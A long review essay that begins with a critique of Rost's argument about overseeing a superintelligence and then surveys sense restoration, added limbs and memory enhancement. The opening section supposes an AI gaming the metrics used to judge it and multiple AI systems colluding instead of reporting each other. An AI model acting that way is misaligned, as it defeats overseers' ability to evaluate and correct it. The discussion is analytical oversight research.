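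His most useful observation is that safeguards can fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can make up for this by questioning its governor in public and eventually appointing someone else. With a superintelligence, the same limits on human understanding might leave people unable to follow its explanations, evaluate its answers to questions or tell whether it deserved to be replaced.

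If three safeguards each miss a serious error one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they always fail together.

Judging the superintelligence by its results might not solve the problem. Its actions might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also predict which figures people would use to judge it, and improve those figures without improving what they were meant to measure. People might then have to rely on the superintelligence to tell them whether the figures were still reliable.

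Rost distinguishes incomprehensible reasoning from reasoning that is merely opaque. In 2016, a Wisconsin court ruled that judges could use a program called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, provided they received warnings about its limits. The company that made COMPAS kept its workings secret, but the program was simple enough that anyone with access could have understood it. Better tools for examining AI systems might likewise solve opacity, but they wouldn't help if the reasoning was too complex for any human mind. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be that complex because its advantage comes from thinking in ways that people can't.

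This is probably the weakest step in his argument. A system could find answers in ways people can't understand and still give them reasons they could check, as with the factors of 8051. Rost grants that his conclusion would change substantially if opacity were the only problem. His concern still applies to the many political questions whose answers have no such easy check.

He also considers the objection that he guaranteed a negative result by applying standards made for human governments to something that isn't human. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions, so they don't reject everything. This answers the charge that the result was guaranteed, but it doesn't show that people should keep all of these standards if a very different kind of government served them better.

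### Why people can already rely on experts

People often depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Most surgical patients, for example, couldn't judge the surgeon's work even if they were awake. Rost would say that the patient and the surgeon still have comparable minds, since the patient could in principle have studied medicine, but a patient without that training still has to rely on the surgeon.

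The patient relies mostly on other people who did study medicine. Another surgeon can give a second opinion, hospitals can compare death rates, and a court can hear expert witnesses if something goes wrong. Legislators who oversee a central bank similarly depend on their own economists. So the governed need somebody who can follow the expert and has no reason to cover up the expert's mistakes, but they don't each need to be able to follow the expert themselves. Rost's premise, as he states it, seems stronger than it needs to be.

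Comparable intelligence is also not enough to keep institutions in check, because institutions can escape control through secrecy or weak rules. The makers of COMPAS were ordinary people, but the court could not make them reveal how the program worked. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union formally objected to a proposed law on the right to strike and other collective action. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said that it did so for lack of political support and that it did not accept their objections.

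Someone can usually judge a surgeon's work, though, because surgeons are human and other people can train to become surgeons. If a superintelligence were far above every person, no amount of training would bring a person to its level, and perhaps only another machine could judge its work.

Rost considers only a single superintelligence, but he concedes that several systems with different goals might keep one another in check. Debate relies on a similar idea. But two systems trained on similar data might make the same mistakes and so miss each other's, and two that could communicate might find it easier to collude than to report each other.

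## Brains given a new sense, colour or limb

A change to the body or brain might close a gap that training can't. Surgeons have given sight to people born blind, biologists have given monkeys a new light-sensitive pigment, and engineers have given people an extra thumb. These changes add to the senses or to movement, so they bear on general intelligence only by analogy. But each gives a brain with settled habits something it never had, and researchers can measure how long the brain takes to use it.

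### Sidney Bradford

Sidney Bradford lost his sight at ten months old and received corneal grafts at 52. The psychologists Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace followed his progress afterwards and described it in *Recovery from Early Blindness* (1963). He could soon read a wall clock, because he was used to feeling the hands of his watch. He could also read capital letters, which he had learned by touch at school, but not lower-case letters, which the school had not taught. A lathe in a museum made little sense to him until he had run his hands over it.

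When he was blind he had crossed busy roads alone, but once he could see, traffic frightened him even when someone was with him. He grew depressed and died in 1960, less than two years after his first operation.

His trouble with roads fits the definition of disorientation, since he did worse with sight than without it. But he was only one man, and his low mood may have contributed. He had also been able to see for most of his first year, so his case can't show what happens to people who have never seen.

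### The first weeks of sight

Project Prakash finds children in India who were born with curable blindness, pays for their treatment and studies how they learn to see. *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”* (Sinha, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) reports that surgeons had by then operated on more than 400 children. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a blind person who knew objects by touch would recognise them by sight if he suddenly became able to see. Researchers could test this question with the children the project treated.

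The answer seems to be no at first. Just after surgery, the children could not pick out by sight an object they had felt with their hands, but some became good at it in as little as a week.

Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, tested two boys in Ethiopia, aged 11 and 13, who were born with cataracts in both eyes. Each felt a wooden shape inside a bag and matched it to one he could see. Each was right in nine of ten trials, and a child who guessed would do at least that well in about one of every 93 sets of ten trials. A third boy, born with a cataract in one eye, was right in six of ten trials. A child who guessed would do at least that well more than a third of the time.

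The two boys' success doesn't contradict the Prakash result, because they took the test four and five days after surgery and may have learned the skill by then. They could also see a hand moving before the operation. Afterwards, each had good or nearly good sight in his better eye, which is unusual after such late surgery. Maimon and colleagues point out that medical records in such cases are often missing, so the cataracts may have let more light through in infancy than anyone knew.

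Movement helps people who have just gained sight to see where one object ends and the next begins. Sinha and colleagues found that it also helps them learn cues they can later use in still pictures. Brain scans showed rapid changes in the visual cortex, even in patients who had been blind for their first twenty years.

Other abilities may never develop. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that kittens and monkeys deprived of sight in the first months of life had permanently abnormal vision, and fewer of their brain cells responded to both eyes. They concluded that the brain has a critical period, after which it can't make up for what it missed. According to some studies, this period ends in people at the age of four or five for binocular depth, the sense of distance that comes from comparing the two eyes' views.

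The two boys had no binocular depth perception, and neither did the third, although he had always had one good eye. Five other children had lost the sight of one eye through injury shortly before surgery, and four of them did have it. This is what we would expect if binocular depth perception has a critical period. But a few days after surgery is too soon to call a deficit permanent, and the third boy's treated eye was still so weak that he could only count fingers a metre away.

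### Years to correct a reach

A newly sighted person can point at things quite soon, but takes much longer to learn to correct their aim when something disturbs it, such as tiredness or new glasses. Senna, Piller and colleagues (2022), in *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts*, tested this in 20 Ethiopian children and adolescents who had cataract surgery between the ages of 5 and 19.

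Each patient pointed at a target while wearing goggles with a prism that shifted their view 11.3 degrees to the right. A cover hid the arm until the fingertip appeared at the end of the movement, so the patient could see each miss but could not correct the movement partway through. Sighted people miss to the right at first, then adjust within a few attempts. When the prism comes off, they miss to the left for a while, which shows that the adjustment has changed how they aim.

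The researchers combined these two effects in an index that runs from 0 for no recalibration to 1 for complete recalibration. Suppose someone still misses by 4.5 degrees at the end of the prism stage, having corrected 6.8 of the 11.3 degrees. With the prism off, they miss by 4.5 degrees the other way. Their index is the average of 6.8 and 4.5, divided by 11.3, which is 0.5.

The patients averaged 0.30, compared with 0.69 for sighted people of the same ages and 0.62 for six- and seven-year-olds. Poor eyesight explained only part of the difference, since another sighted group scored 0.57 when looking through filters that matched each patient's blur. The sighted groups were German, so schooling and upbringing also differed, but it is hard to see why these would affect pointing so much.

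Sharper sight did not help immediately. Four patients could see well enough to take the test before surgery, and they took it again a few days afterwards. They could now make out stripes about twice as fine, but their average index fell from 0.24 to 0.16, which could easily be chance with only four people. Thirteen patients retook the test 4 to 16 months after their first test after surgery, and their average index rose from 0.24 to 0.41, although their eyesight had not improved significantly.

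To estimate how long recovery takes, Senna and colleagues fitted a curve to all the results from after surgery. At t years, the expected index is

0.57 × (1 − e^(−1.5t)).

On this curve, the gap between the patients and the sighted group with blurred vision halves about every five and a half months, and after two years the patients have closed 95 per cent of it, though the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from three to sixteen months. Because the researchers fixed the end of the curve at the blurred group's average, it shows how fast patients would improve if they caught up fully, but not whether they would catch up or level off below that average.

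Their eyesight remained poor. The patients' average acuity after surgery was roughly 20/120 by the conversion that Senna and colleagues use for legal blindness, so they had to be 20 feet away to see what a person with standard vision sees from 120 feet. Some of the gap between their sight and ordinary sight may therefore be permanent, even for patients who learn to use their vision very well.

Fourteen of the patients had also taken part in a study of how people combine sight with touch, and those who combined them better also tended to recalibrate better. Senna and colleagues suspect that both skills depend on learning which place in one sense corresponds to which place in another. *Audiovisual spatial recalibration but not integration is shaped by early sensory experience* describes tests of 11 people who were born blind and had surgery at ages from 5 months to 33 years, using lights and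 sounds that came from slightly different places. Early experience affected how much a mismatch changed their later judgements, but not how they combined a light and a sound at the time. So a patient may be able to combine two senses before being able to use one to correct the other.

### Hearing where things are

Sight may also improve hearing, since it shows more exactly where a sound came from. *Multisensory training improves the development of spatial cognition after sight restoration* describes one test of this, called sound bisection. A person hears three sounds from different places, one after another, and says whether the second was closer to the first or to the third.

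*The power of vision* (Senna, Piller and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients tested after surgery did better at this than patients tested before it, though still worse than sighted people. It also reports that patients soon became almost as good as sighted people at locating a single sound. A review by Czarnek-Chudzik, Toro and colleagues (2024), *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation*, appears to have reversed the first result. It reports that patients did better before surgery than after it, which would be an example of disorientation because a new sense would have damaged an old one.

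The corrected result suggests that new sight can begin to improve another sense even after years of blindness. Bisection, the harder judgement, involves relating three places to one another and lags behind the simpler one. Training can help, as patients in the multisensory training study did better at bisection afterwards.

### A third pigment for monkeys

Much smaller additions can work more quickly. Most people's colour vision depends on three kinds of cone cell in the eye, called S, M and L because they respond best to short, medium or long wavelengths. Male squirrel monkeys have only two kinds and confuse some colours, much as red-green colour-blind people do.

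In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (2009), Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues used a virus to carry the human gene for the L pigment into the eyes of two adult male squirrel monkeys. About 20 weeks later, the monkeys began to pass colour tests they had always failed. They improved at about the time the new pigment had become plentiful, so they seem to have needed little or no extra time to learn to use it.

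A retina that never had L cones could use the new signal because some of its cells already subtract the signals of surrounding cones from that of a central one. Isherwood, Joyce and colleagues (2020) explain in *Plasticity in perception* that the cells that carry red-green information in people also carry information about lightness. In a retina with only M cones at the longer wavelengths, such a cell would subtract M from M, which is useful for detecting edges. If the central cone starts to make L pigment, the same cell subtracts M from L without any new wiring, and its signal now varies with colour as well.

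But the brain has to learn which cones have changed. L and M cones seem to differ only in their pigment, so the brain has no separate chemical label to tell them apart. Benson, Manning and Brainard (2014), in *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images*, showed that the images reaching the eye could supply this information. They simulated the responses of a patch of 400 cones to two million pieces of natural scenes, and measured how closely the responses of each pair of cones rose and fell together. Nearby cones tended to respond together, and at the same distance, two cones of the same kind did so more than two of different kinds.

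Their program used only these agreements to place the cones on a map, with similar cones close together. The cones fell into separate clusters, and in a typical human retina the program sorted every L and M cone correctly. In many other cases it could also determine whether a retina contained one or two kinds of longer-wavelength cone. It did worse when one kind was very rare or the two pigments were very similar. This shows that the information is available to a brain, but not that an adult monkey's brain uses it.

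### A new dimension of colour or only better detection?

The tests did not settle what the monkeys had gained. Peli (2020) reports in *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* that before treatment the monkeys could find a red disc on a grey background but not a green one, and that afterwards they could find both. He repeats an objection by Frans Cornelissen and Eli Brenner that nobody tested whether the monkeys could tell the two discs apart.

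Suppose a green light and a red light produce the following responses in the two kinds of cone.

| Light | M response | L response | M plus L | L minus M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 8 | 18 | −2 |
| Red | 10 | 16 | 26 | 6 |
| The same red, dimmed | 6.9 | 11.1 | 18 | 4.2 |

An eye with only M cones can't tell the first two lights apart, because both give a signal of 10. If the brain adds the new L signals to the old M signals as though all the cones were still the same, the red light gives a larger total than the green one. The monkey can then tell them apart only by brightness, and dimming the red light until the totals match makes them look the same. If the brain instead keeps the two signals separate and subtracts one from the other, the result is negative for green and positive for red at any brightness, which would give the monkey a new dimension of colour.

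In Cornelissen and Brenner's simulations, adding the new pigment to some of the cones was not enough to let a monkey distinguish red from green. They proposed training the monkeys directly to do so. Peli thinks even success at this might be misleading. Only part of each retina received the pigment, so a monkey could look at a disc first with the treated part and then with the untreated part and notice the change. Colour-blind drivers can do something similar with a strip of red filter at the top of their glasses, which makes a red traffic light look bright and a green one look dim but does not give them normal colour vision.

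Isherwood and colleagues accept that the monkeys' colour discrimination became three-dimensional, but they leave open whether the new signal used existing pathways or the brain recalibrated itself. They also note that more kinds of receptor don't guarantee more dimensions of colour. Some women carry genes for a fourth kind of cone, and researchers have found it difficult to establish whether any of them see an extra dimension.

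The treatment clearly let the monkeys detect something new, without a long delay, but whether they gained a new dimension remains unproven. Colour-blind people can learn to pass a colour test without any change to their eyes. In a study that Peli describes, ten colour-blind people practised a standard test at home, arranging coloured caps in order, for 70 minutes on average. Five then got it perfectly right. Several said they had used brightness to help them.

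No one has added a colour channel to a person in this way. Weener, Khachatryan and Baziyan (2026) rate the idea as theoretical in *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*. Contact lenses have let people see near-infrared light as a proof of concept, but they do this by converting it into visible light, which the wearer detects with the same three kinds of cone as before.

### Robotic thumbs

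The Third Thumb is a robotic digit worn beside the little finger of the right hand. The wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes. Pressing with one toe bends the thumb, and pressing with the other moves it sideways.

Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural body representation*, had people train with the robotic thumb for five days, in the laboratory and in daily life. The participants learned to do things with one hand that normally take two. They improved even when they could not see the thumb or had to do something else at the same time, and came to feel more strongly that it was part of their body.

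Brain scans also showed a slight change in how the brain represented the hand. The patterns of activity for moving different natural fingers became less distinct, even though the participants were not wearing the device in the scanner. They had also begun to coordinate their natural fingers differently when using it. The change in the scans may reflect those new habits or a small loss of separate control over the fingers. Training lasted only five days, so the results can't show the long-term effects on the hand.

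Some changes appear within minutes. In *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* (2021), Rossi, Salvietti and colleagues gave 30 adults up to three minutes to practise with a different robotic thumb. The participants then imagined grasping objects with and without it while the researchers stimulated the motor cortex with magnetic pulses and measured how strongly several muscles responded. The response in a muscle that bends the fingers rose in both cases, but the response in a muscle that moves the thumb rose only when participants imagined a natural grasp.

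Rossi and colleagues suggest that the brain may quickly include the device in its picture of the body. A simpler reading is that people who expect a robot to do the thumb's job plan to use their own thumb less, which would require no new representation.

### People born with six fingers

About one person in 500 is born with an extra finger or toe, and surgeons often remove extra fingers soon after birth. In *Augmented manipulation ability in humans with six-fingered hands*, Mehring, Akselrod and colleagues (2019) studied two people who had kept theirs, a 17-year-old boy and his 52-year-old mother. Both had a fully formed extra finger between the thumb and index finger on each hand.

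Scans of the boy's hand showed that his extra finger had its own muscles and nerves. When he moved it, his brain activity was distinct from that for any other finger. Both he and his mother could press with their extra fingers about as independently as other people do with their thumbs.

To measure how much the extra finger added, the researchers treated each finger as resting, bending or straightening. Five fingers then have 3^5, or 243, possible combinations, and six have 729. The variety of movement, measured as entropy, can be at most 7.9 bits for five fingers and 9.5 bits for six. While handling objects, the two six-fingered people exceeded the five-finger maximum and came close to the six-finger maximum. They moved no more slowly than other people, so the extra finger did not seem to burden the rest of the hand.

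They also played a video game in which six boxes moved up and down at different speeds, and they had to press a key for each one at the right moment. Over five days, they learned it as well with one six-fingered hand as with two hands, using five fingers of one and one of the other. Someone with ordinary hands would need both hands. Only two people took part, both from the same family, so other people's extra fingers may be less useful, particularly as many are not fully developed.

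### Where the neural resources come from

An artificial hand can use the nerves and the part of the brain that controlled the hand it replaces, but a person with two healthy hands has no spare nerves or brain area for a third. In *Impact of supplementary sensory feedback on the control and embodiment in human movement augmentation*, Pinardi, Longo and colleagues (2023) name this lack as one reason why extra robotic limbs are hard to control. The user must also move the new limb independently of the natural ones while using them all at once.

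The Third Thumb avoids this problem by using two toes for control, one for each direction the thumb moves. The wearer has no more independent signals to send than before, but can now use two of them at the hand. This is more useful when sitting at a table than when the toes are needed for balance. The device extends what the person can do, but probably doesn't increase their capacity.

The six-fingered hand does appear to add capacity, since it has extra muscles and nerves and a distinct pattern of brain activity. The two people studied were born with it, so their brains could develop along with it. Mehring and colleagues found no movement problems to suggest that it had impaired control of another part of the body. But they tested mainly hand movements, and a small impairment elsewhere would be hard to detect in two people.

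An adult who receives a new limb probably can't rely on growing so much dedicated tissue. The brain may have some unused capacity, or it may have to use the same cells for more than one purpose. The less distinct finger patterns after thumb training might be a sign of the second. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would have to train people for months and test whether their toes and natural fingers got worse at anything. Pinardi and colleagues also call for much longer experiments.

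### What makes an addition quick to use

How well an addition fits what the brain already does seems to be the best predictor of how quickly the brain learns to use it. The monkeys' new pigment altered a signal that their retinas were already comparing with others. Bradford could read the letters whose shapes he already knew. People with suitable skills also do better with robotic thumbs. In *Playing the piano with a robotic third thumb*, Shafti, Haar and colleagues (2021) fitted pianists and beginners with a thumb that they controlled partly with the foot. The players' earlier scores for coordinating hands and feet explained much of how well they played with it.

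Retinal implants, which electrically stimulate a blind person's eye to produce spots of light, show what can happen when the fit is poor. Peli cites interviews with 16 people who had one of two such implants. They described the result as fundamentally different from natural vision, and it did not become more natural with time. But a newer implant has arguably restored reading to people with one form of macular degeneration, according to Weener and colleagues. Those people had seen normally for most of their lives, so they already knew how to read by sight.

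The age at which the change happens also matters, more for some abilities than others. The two monkeys and the thumb wearers made progress within weeks or days as adults, but children born with cataracts may permanently lack binocular depth perception after surgery at 11 or 13. The adults could probably rely on circuits that had developed normally, while the children needed circuits that early sight normally shapes. Some researchers also think that infants' initially blurred vision helps them learn, a benefit that patients treated late would miss. Age is hard to separate from experience, though, since a patient who has surgery at 15 has also spent 15 years learning to manage without sight.

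Feedback is the third influence, and the easiest to change. The wearer of a robotic thumb can see at once whether it has gripped a cup. In *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning*, researchers numbed some participants' big toes with a local anaesthetic before they learned to use the Third Thumb. These participants could still learn, presumably by watching the thumb, but they took longer to learn to move it on its own and did worse when they had to think about something else. The kind of feedback also matters. In an experiment reviewed by Pinardi and colleagues, blindfolded people followed a robot arm through vibrations on the leg. After about half an hour of training, they were faster and more accurate when the vibrations conveyed the position of the end of the arm than when they conveyed the forces in its joints.

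Fast improvement on a task with plenty of feedback can still be narrow. Peli and his colleagues trained people with normal sight to recognise ten words from images so blurred that only the length and rough outline remained. By the end of training, they named the right word 97.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then mixed those ten words with 50 untrained words of similar shape. On the new words, accuracy had risen only from 14 to 24 per cent.

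## Attempts to enlarge memory and intelligence in brains

A new pigment or an extra thumb gives a brain more to sense or control, but it probably doesn't make the brain a better learner in general. A few experiments have tried to do that, mostly in mice and at least once in monkeys. Some people also remember far more than others without any treatment. None of these differences is nearly as large as the gap between an ape and a person, but they give some evidence on whether a brain can remember more without getting worse at something else.

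### Mice with extra NR2B

The connection between two brain cells tends to strengthen when both are active at once. The NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving cell, helps to detect this. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* explains that the receptor responds only when a chemical signal arrives from the sending cell while the receiving cell is already electrically active. Some of these receptors contain a part called NR2B, which keeps them open for longer and so gives the two events more time to coincide. Young animals make more NR2B than adults do.

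In 1999, Joe Tsien's laboratory at Princeton tested whether this decline makes adults learn less well. The researchers gave mice, nicknamed Doogie, an added gene that kept NR2B levels high in the forebrain. *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* (Flinn, 2016) reviews this experiment and a later one from the same laboratory.

The altered mice had better memories on every test. Mice sniff new objects longer than familiar ones, so the researchers tested memory by placing a familiar object beside a new one. Both altered and ordinary mice remembered the familiar object at first, but only the altered mice still did after three days. The altered mice also froze more than ordinary mice when they returned to a cage where they had received a shock, even ten days later. When the researchers kept putting them back without shocking them, the altered mice stopped freezing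 sooner, so their stronger memory didn't keep them from learning that the shocks had stopped.

In a third test, the mice had to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. The two groups started out level. The altered mice learned faster, finding the platform sooner in the third and fourth sessions, but the ordinary mice then caught up.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, also reported better memory in rats with extra NR2B. Cui, Jin and colleagues (2011), in *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation*, reported better working memory in mice. According to Boston University's *Mighty Mice Stay Smarter Longer*, the altered mice kept their advantage into old age, about 15 to 18 months for a mouse.

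But the result may not hold for every mouse, since the 1999 study used only males. When other researchers tried to repeat it with both sexes, altered males tended to learn the water maze faster than ordinary males, but altered females tended to be slower than ordinary females. The altered mice were also no better at recognising new objects. Most of the positive results come from Tsien and his collaborators, so another group's failure to fully repeat them deserves some weight.

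### Two weeks in a box of toys

In the second experiment that Flinn reviews, half of the altered mice and half of the ordinary ones spent three hours a day for two weeks in a large box with toys, tunnels, a wheel and hidden chews. The researchers changed everything in the box every two days. The other mice stayed in standard cages.

Two weeks in the box brought ordinary mice up to the level of the altered mice on the fear tests, but the altered mice did not improve. On the harder task of recognising objects, ordinary mice from the box did as well as altered mice from standard cages, and altered mice from the box did best. The box also raised the amount of NR2B in ordinary mice by 250 per cent.

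An ordinary mouse in a bare cage isn't using all the capacity it could have, so part of the gene's apparent benefit may come from comparing altered mice with deprived ones. Flinn notes that most laboratory animals get no enrichment. But on the harder test, the gene and enrichment together did more than either alone, so the gene was not merely a substitute for enrichment. The clerk with eight places in working memory similarly needed both the places and practice in using them.

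### A cost in lasting pain

*Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2001) reports that the altered mice reacted to brief pain just as ordinary mice did, but more strongly to inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* adds that one and three days after an injection that causes inflammation, a normally harmless touch bothered the altered mice more than it did ordinary mice.

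The altered mice had extra NR2B in two forebrain areas that process pain, but not in the spinal cord. Presumably the same signals arrived from the body and the forebrain responded to them more strongly. Ordinary animals show something similar on a smaller scale. According to *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain*, lasting inflammation raises NR2B in one of these areas, and drugs that block NR2B make the animals less sensitive again. If lasting pain depends partly on the same process as memory, a change that strengthens memory is likely to strengthen lasting pain too.

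This is a real drawback, but the mice did not become confused, and nothing in these tests suggests that they had more memory than they could use.

### Human cells in mice and a human gene in monkeys

In 2013 a team at the University of Rochester, led by Steven Goldman and Maiken Nedergaard, injected human cells into the brains of newborn mice whose immune systems were too weak to reject them. The cells were precursors of glia, which surround neurons and help them work. The human cells spread through the forebrain, and many grew into astrocytes, a type of glial cell that is much larger in people than in mice. Signals travelled through these cells about three times as fast as through the mice's own astrocytes.

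As adults, the mice learned faster than untreated mice on several tasks, including fear conditioning and finding the exit from a maze. Mice given glial precursors from other mice did not improve, so neither the surgery nor simply having more young cells explains the gain. The faster learners still had mouse neurons, so the result doesn't show that they came to think in any way like people.

The experiment with monkeys is harder to interpret. In 2019 Bing Su of the Kunming Institute of Zoology and his colleagues described 11 rhesus macaques that carried copies of the human gene MCPH1, which affects how the brain grows. The monkeys' brains matured more slowly than usual, as human brains do, but did not end up larger. In a test where a monkey sees a picture, waits, and then picks it out from others, the altered monkeys remembered better and responded faster than ordinary ones.

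Only about five of the altered monkeys took this test, too few for a reliable estimate of the gain. They also had the human copies of MCPH1 in addition to their own, so the effect might come from having more of the gene rather than from having the human version. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a group of macaques with extra copies of the macaque gene.

### Shereshevsky

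The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, a man with an extraordinary memory, for nearly thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky was a newspaper reporter who never took notes. He could study a long table of numbers for a few minutes and repeat it in any direction, and he recalled some lists when tested without warning more than fifteen years later. He turned each item into a picture and placed the pictures along a street he imagined walking down. When he left out an item, he had usually placed its picture where it was hard to see, as when he put an egg against a white wall.

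He also had difficulties that most people don't. Every word called up a picture, which made poems and figures of speech hard for him to understand. He found faces hard to remember because their expressions kept changing. He once memorised a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on, without noticing that each row started one number higher than the last.

In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, a learner with too small a memory can't find patterns. Someone with an ordinary memory has to find the pattern in a long list to remember it, but Shereshevsky's case suggests that a learner with a large memory may not look for one, because it can store the whole list without it.

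Shereshevsky's case is weak evidence for a general law. He had strong synaesthesia, so a sound could also give him a colour or a taste. This may have caused both his memory and his confusion, in which case someone who gained memory in another way might not be confused. He later performed on stage as a mnemonist, so some of his skill came from practice. Luria also couldn't compare him with his earlier self, because he had never had an ordinary memory. The case can show that a person is able to remember a list for fifteen years, but not which of Shereshevsky's unusual traits caused the others.

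### People who remember almost every day

People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date going back decades, and what day of the week it was. James McGaugh and his colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, described the first known case in 2006. The woman they studied called her memory "totally exhausting" because one recollection kept leading to another and she couldn't stop them.

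Later studies included more people. In 2012 the Irvine group tested 11 people with superior memory and found that they did about as well as others on most standard laboratory tests of memory. They also tended to have obsessive habits. In 2016 the group asked people with and without superior memory about events in their past. Both recalled the same number of events from a week earlier, but those with superior memory recalled more from a month, a year and ten years earlier.

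This suggests that they take in an ordinary amount and lose less of it. They may lose less because they go over their memories repeatedly, which would fit their obsessive habits, though the habits might just as well result from the memories. They don't seem to have a larger working memory, so on the definitions used here it is doubtful that they have much more capacity than anyone else.

People with superior memory can also form false memories. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tried several standard ways of producing them on 20 people with superior memory and 38 without. In one, people studied a list of related words and were then tested to see whether they "remembered" a related word that was never on it. The people with superior memory made such errors about as often as the others.

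Some of them find their memories a burden, but they hold down jobs and understand figures of speech, so remembering a great deal doesn't have to cause the kind of confusion Shereshevsky had. The evidence on how they feel about their memories is weaker, because most of them contacted researchers after hearing about the condition, and distress may make people more or less likely to do that.

### The Algernon argument

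In Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation makes a mouse and then a man far more intelligent, but both later lose what they gained. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named a rule after the story and stated it in a 2002 mailing-list post: "Any simple attempted enhancement to human intelligence is probably a net evolutionary disadvantage."

1. Better memory or intelligence would have helped our ancestors to leave more surviving children.
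2. A simple change, such as a mutation in one gene, could have produced it.
3. That mutation occurred and has had time to spread.
4. It had no cost large enough to cancel the benefit.

If a change to the brain had been useful, easy to evolve, around long enough to spread, and free of hidden drawbacks, nearly everyone would already have it. So anyone who proposes a new enhancement has to explain which of these conditions it fails. If it meets the first three, it probably has a hidden drawback.

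The NR2B mice are a good test because the change is simple and mammals already control it. Mammals' brains make less NR2B from about the time of sexual maturity, and Boston University's article raises the question of why they do this if more NR2B would help. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest one reason: the altered mice are more sensitive to pain, which would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild.

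That is plausible, but nobody has shown that pain causes the decline. A mouse that protects a sore paw for longer might even heal better. The argument is also hard to refute in this form, because it predicts only an unspecified drawback. If researchers look for one and find nothing, a defender can always say they looked in the wrong place.

### Yudkowsky's stronger version

Yudkowsky later argued that the problem is more fundamental than the drawbacks of any single change. Evolution has tested each part of the brain only alongside the other parts as they are now, so changing those other parts may take it outside the range of conditions in which it works.

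Yudkowsky's example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People who have it are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, but struggle with shapes and arithmetic. He draws on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who notes that the back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are spared. The frontal lobes have not grown, but they are large relative to the rest of the cortex, so their signals may override other signals too often. If so, enlarging the frontal lobes of a healthy person might have similar effects. He also mentions psychosis, which a slight chemical imbalance may cause.

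The danger would grow with every change, because each one would move the brain further from the conditions that evolution tested. Suppose the first change has a 90 per cent chance of doing no harm, the second 80 per cent, and so on down to 40 per cent for the sixth. The chance that all six succeed is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. If the chance stayed at 90 per cent for every change, it would be 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but the overall chance of success depends heavily on whether each change makes the next one riskier.

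Yudkowsky thinks someone who fully understood a brain could upgrade it by changing a part and everything that depended on it at the same time. He objects to people talking about becoming a hundred times as intelligent as if it were a matter of turning a dial. He thinks a change that large, made all at once, might amount to replacing the person.

Readers of his essay raised some good objections. One thought that people with Williams syndrome might talk well because talking is what they can practise, much as people without arms become skilled with their feet. Another pointed out that their language is less exceptional than it sounds, since they make certain grammatical errors and learn a new language no faster than anyone else. A third said that biological systems generally tolerate quite large changes in their chemical concentrations.

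The experiments with mice support that last point more than Yudkowsky's. In ordinary mice, two weeks with toys more than tripled the amount of a receptor part, and the mice learned better. The Rochester mice also learned better, even though they had cells throughout their forebrains from another species, which had never worked alongside mouse neurons during evolution. But these were single changes, tested with fairly simple tasks, and mice can't report whether their minds feel wrong. Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about long series of changes, which nobody seems to have tried.

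### Three kinds of exception

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) accept that what evolution produced is often hard to improve on, but describe three situations in which people could reasonably hope to do better. Each gives a reason to reject part of the Algernon argument.

A changed tradeoff is one in which a drawback that used to matter no longer does. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in a newborn. A brain that used more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, and a larger one was dangerous at birth because the head had to fit through the birth canal. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so a treatment that made the brain grow for slightly longer in infancy might have real benefits and tolerable drawbacks for them. Stimulants that reduce sleep are harder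 to justify this way, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does.

Value discordance is a difference between what people want and what evolution rewards. A drug might make someone better at mathematics but less interested in having children. Evolution would have removed such a trait, but the person might be delighted with it. Bostrom and Sandberg add the condition that anyone proposing a treatment should be able to say what its evolutionary disadvantage was. If no one can identify the disadvantage, it may turn out to be something people would mind a great deal, as with the mice's pain.

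Evolutionary restrictions are limits on what evolution can build or has had time to build. It can't make silicon chips, for example, and because it can't plan ahead, it may never reach an improvement that requires several changes at once if each is harmful alone. The human cells in the Rochester mice seem to be something evolution couldn't have produced, since no mutation could have put them there. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that an evolutionary restriction applies only if evolution also had no other way to get the same result. Mice might have evolved larger astrocytes in small steps, and since they haven't, larger astrocytes may have a drawback that the experiment didn't find.

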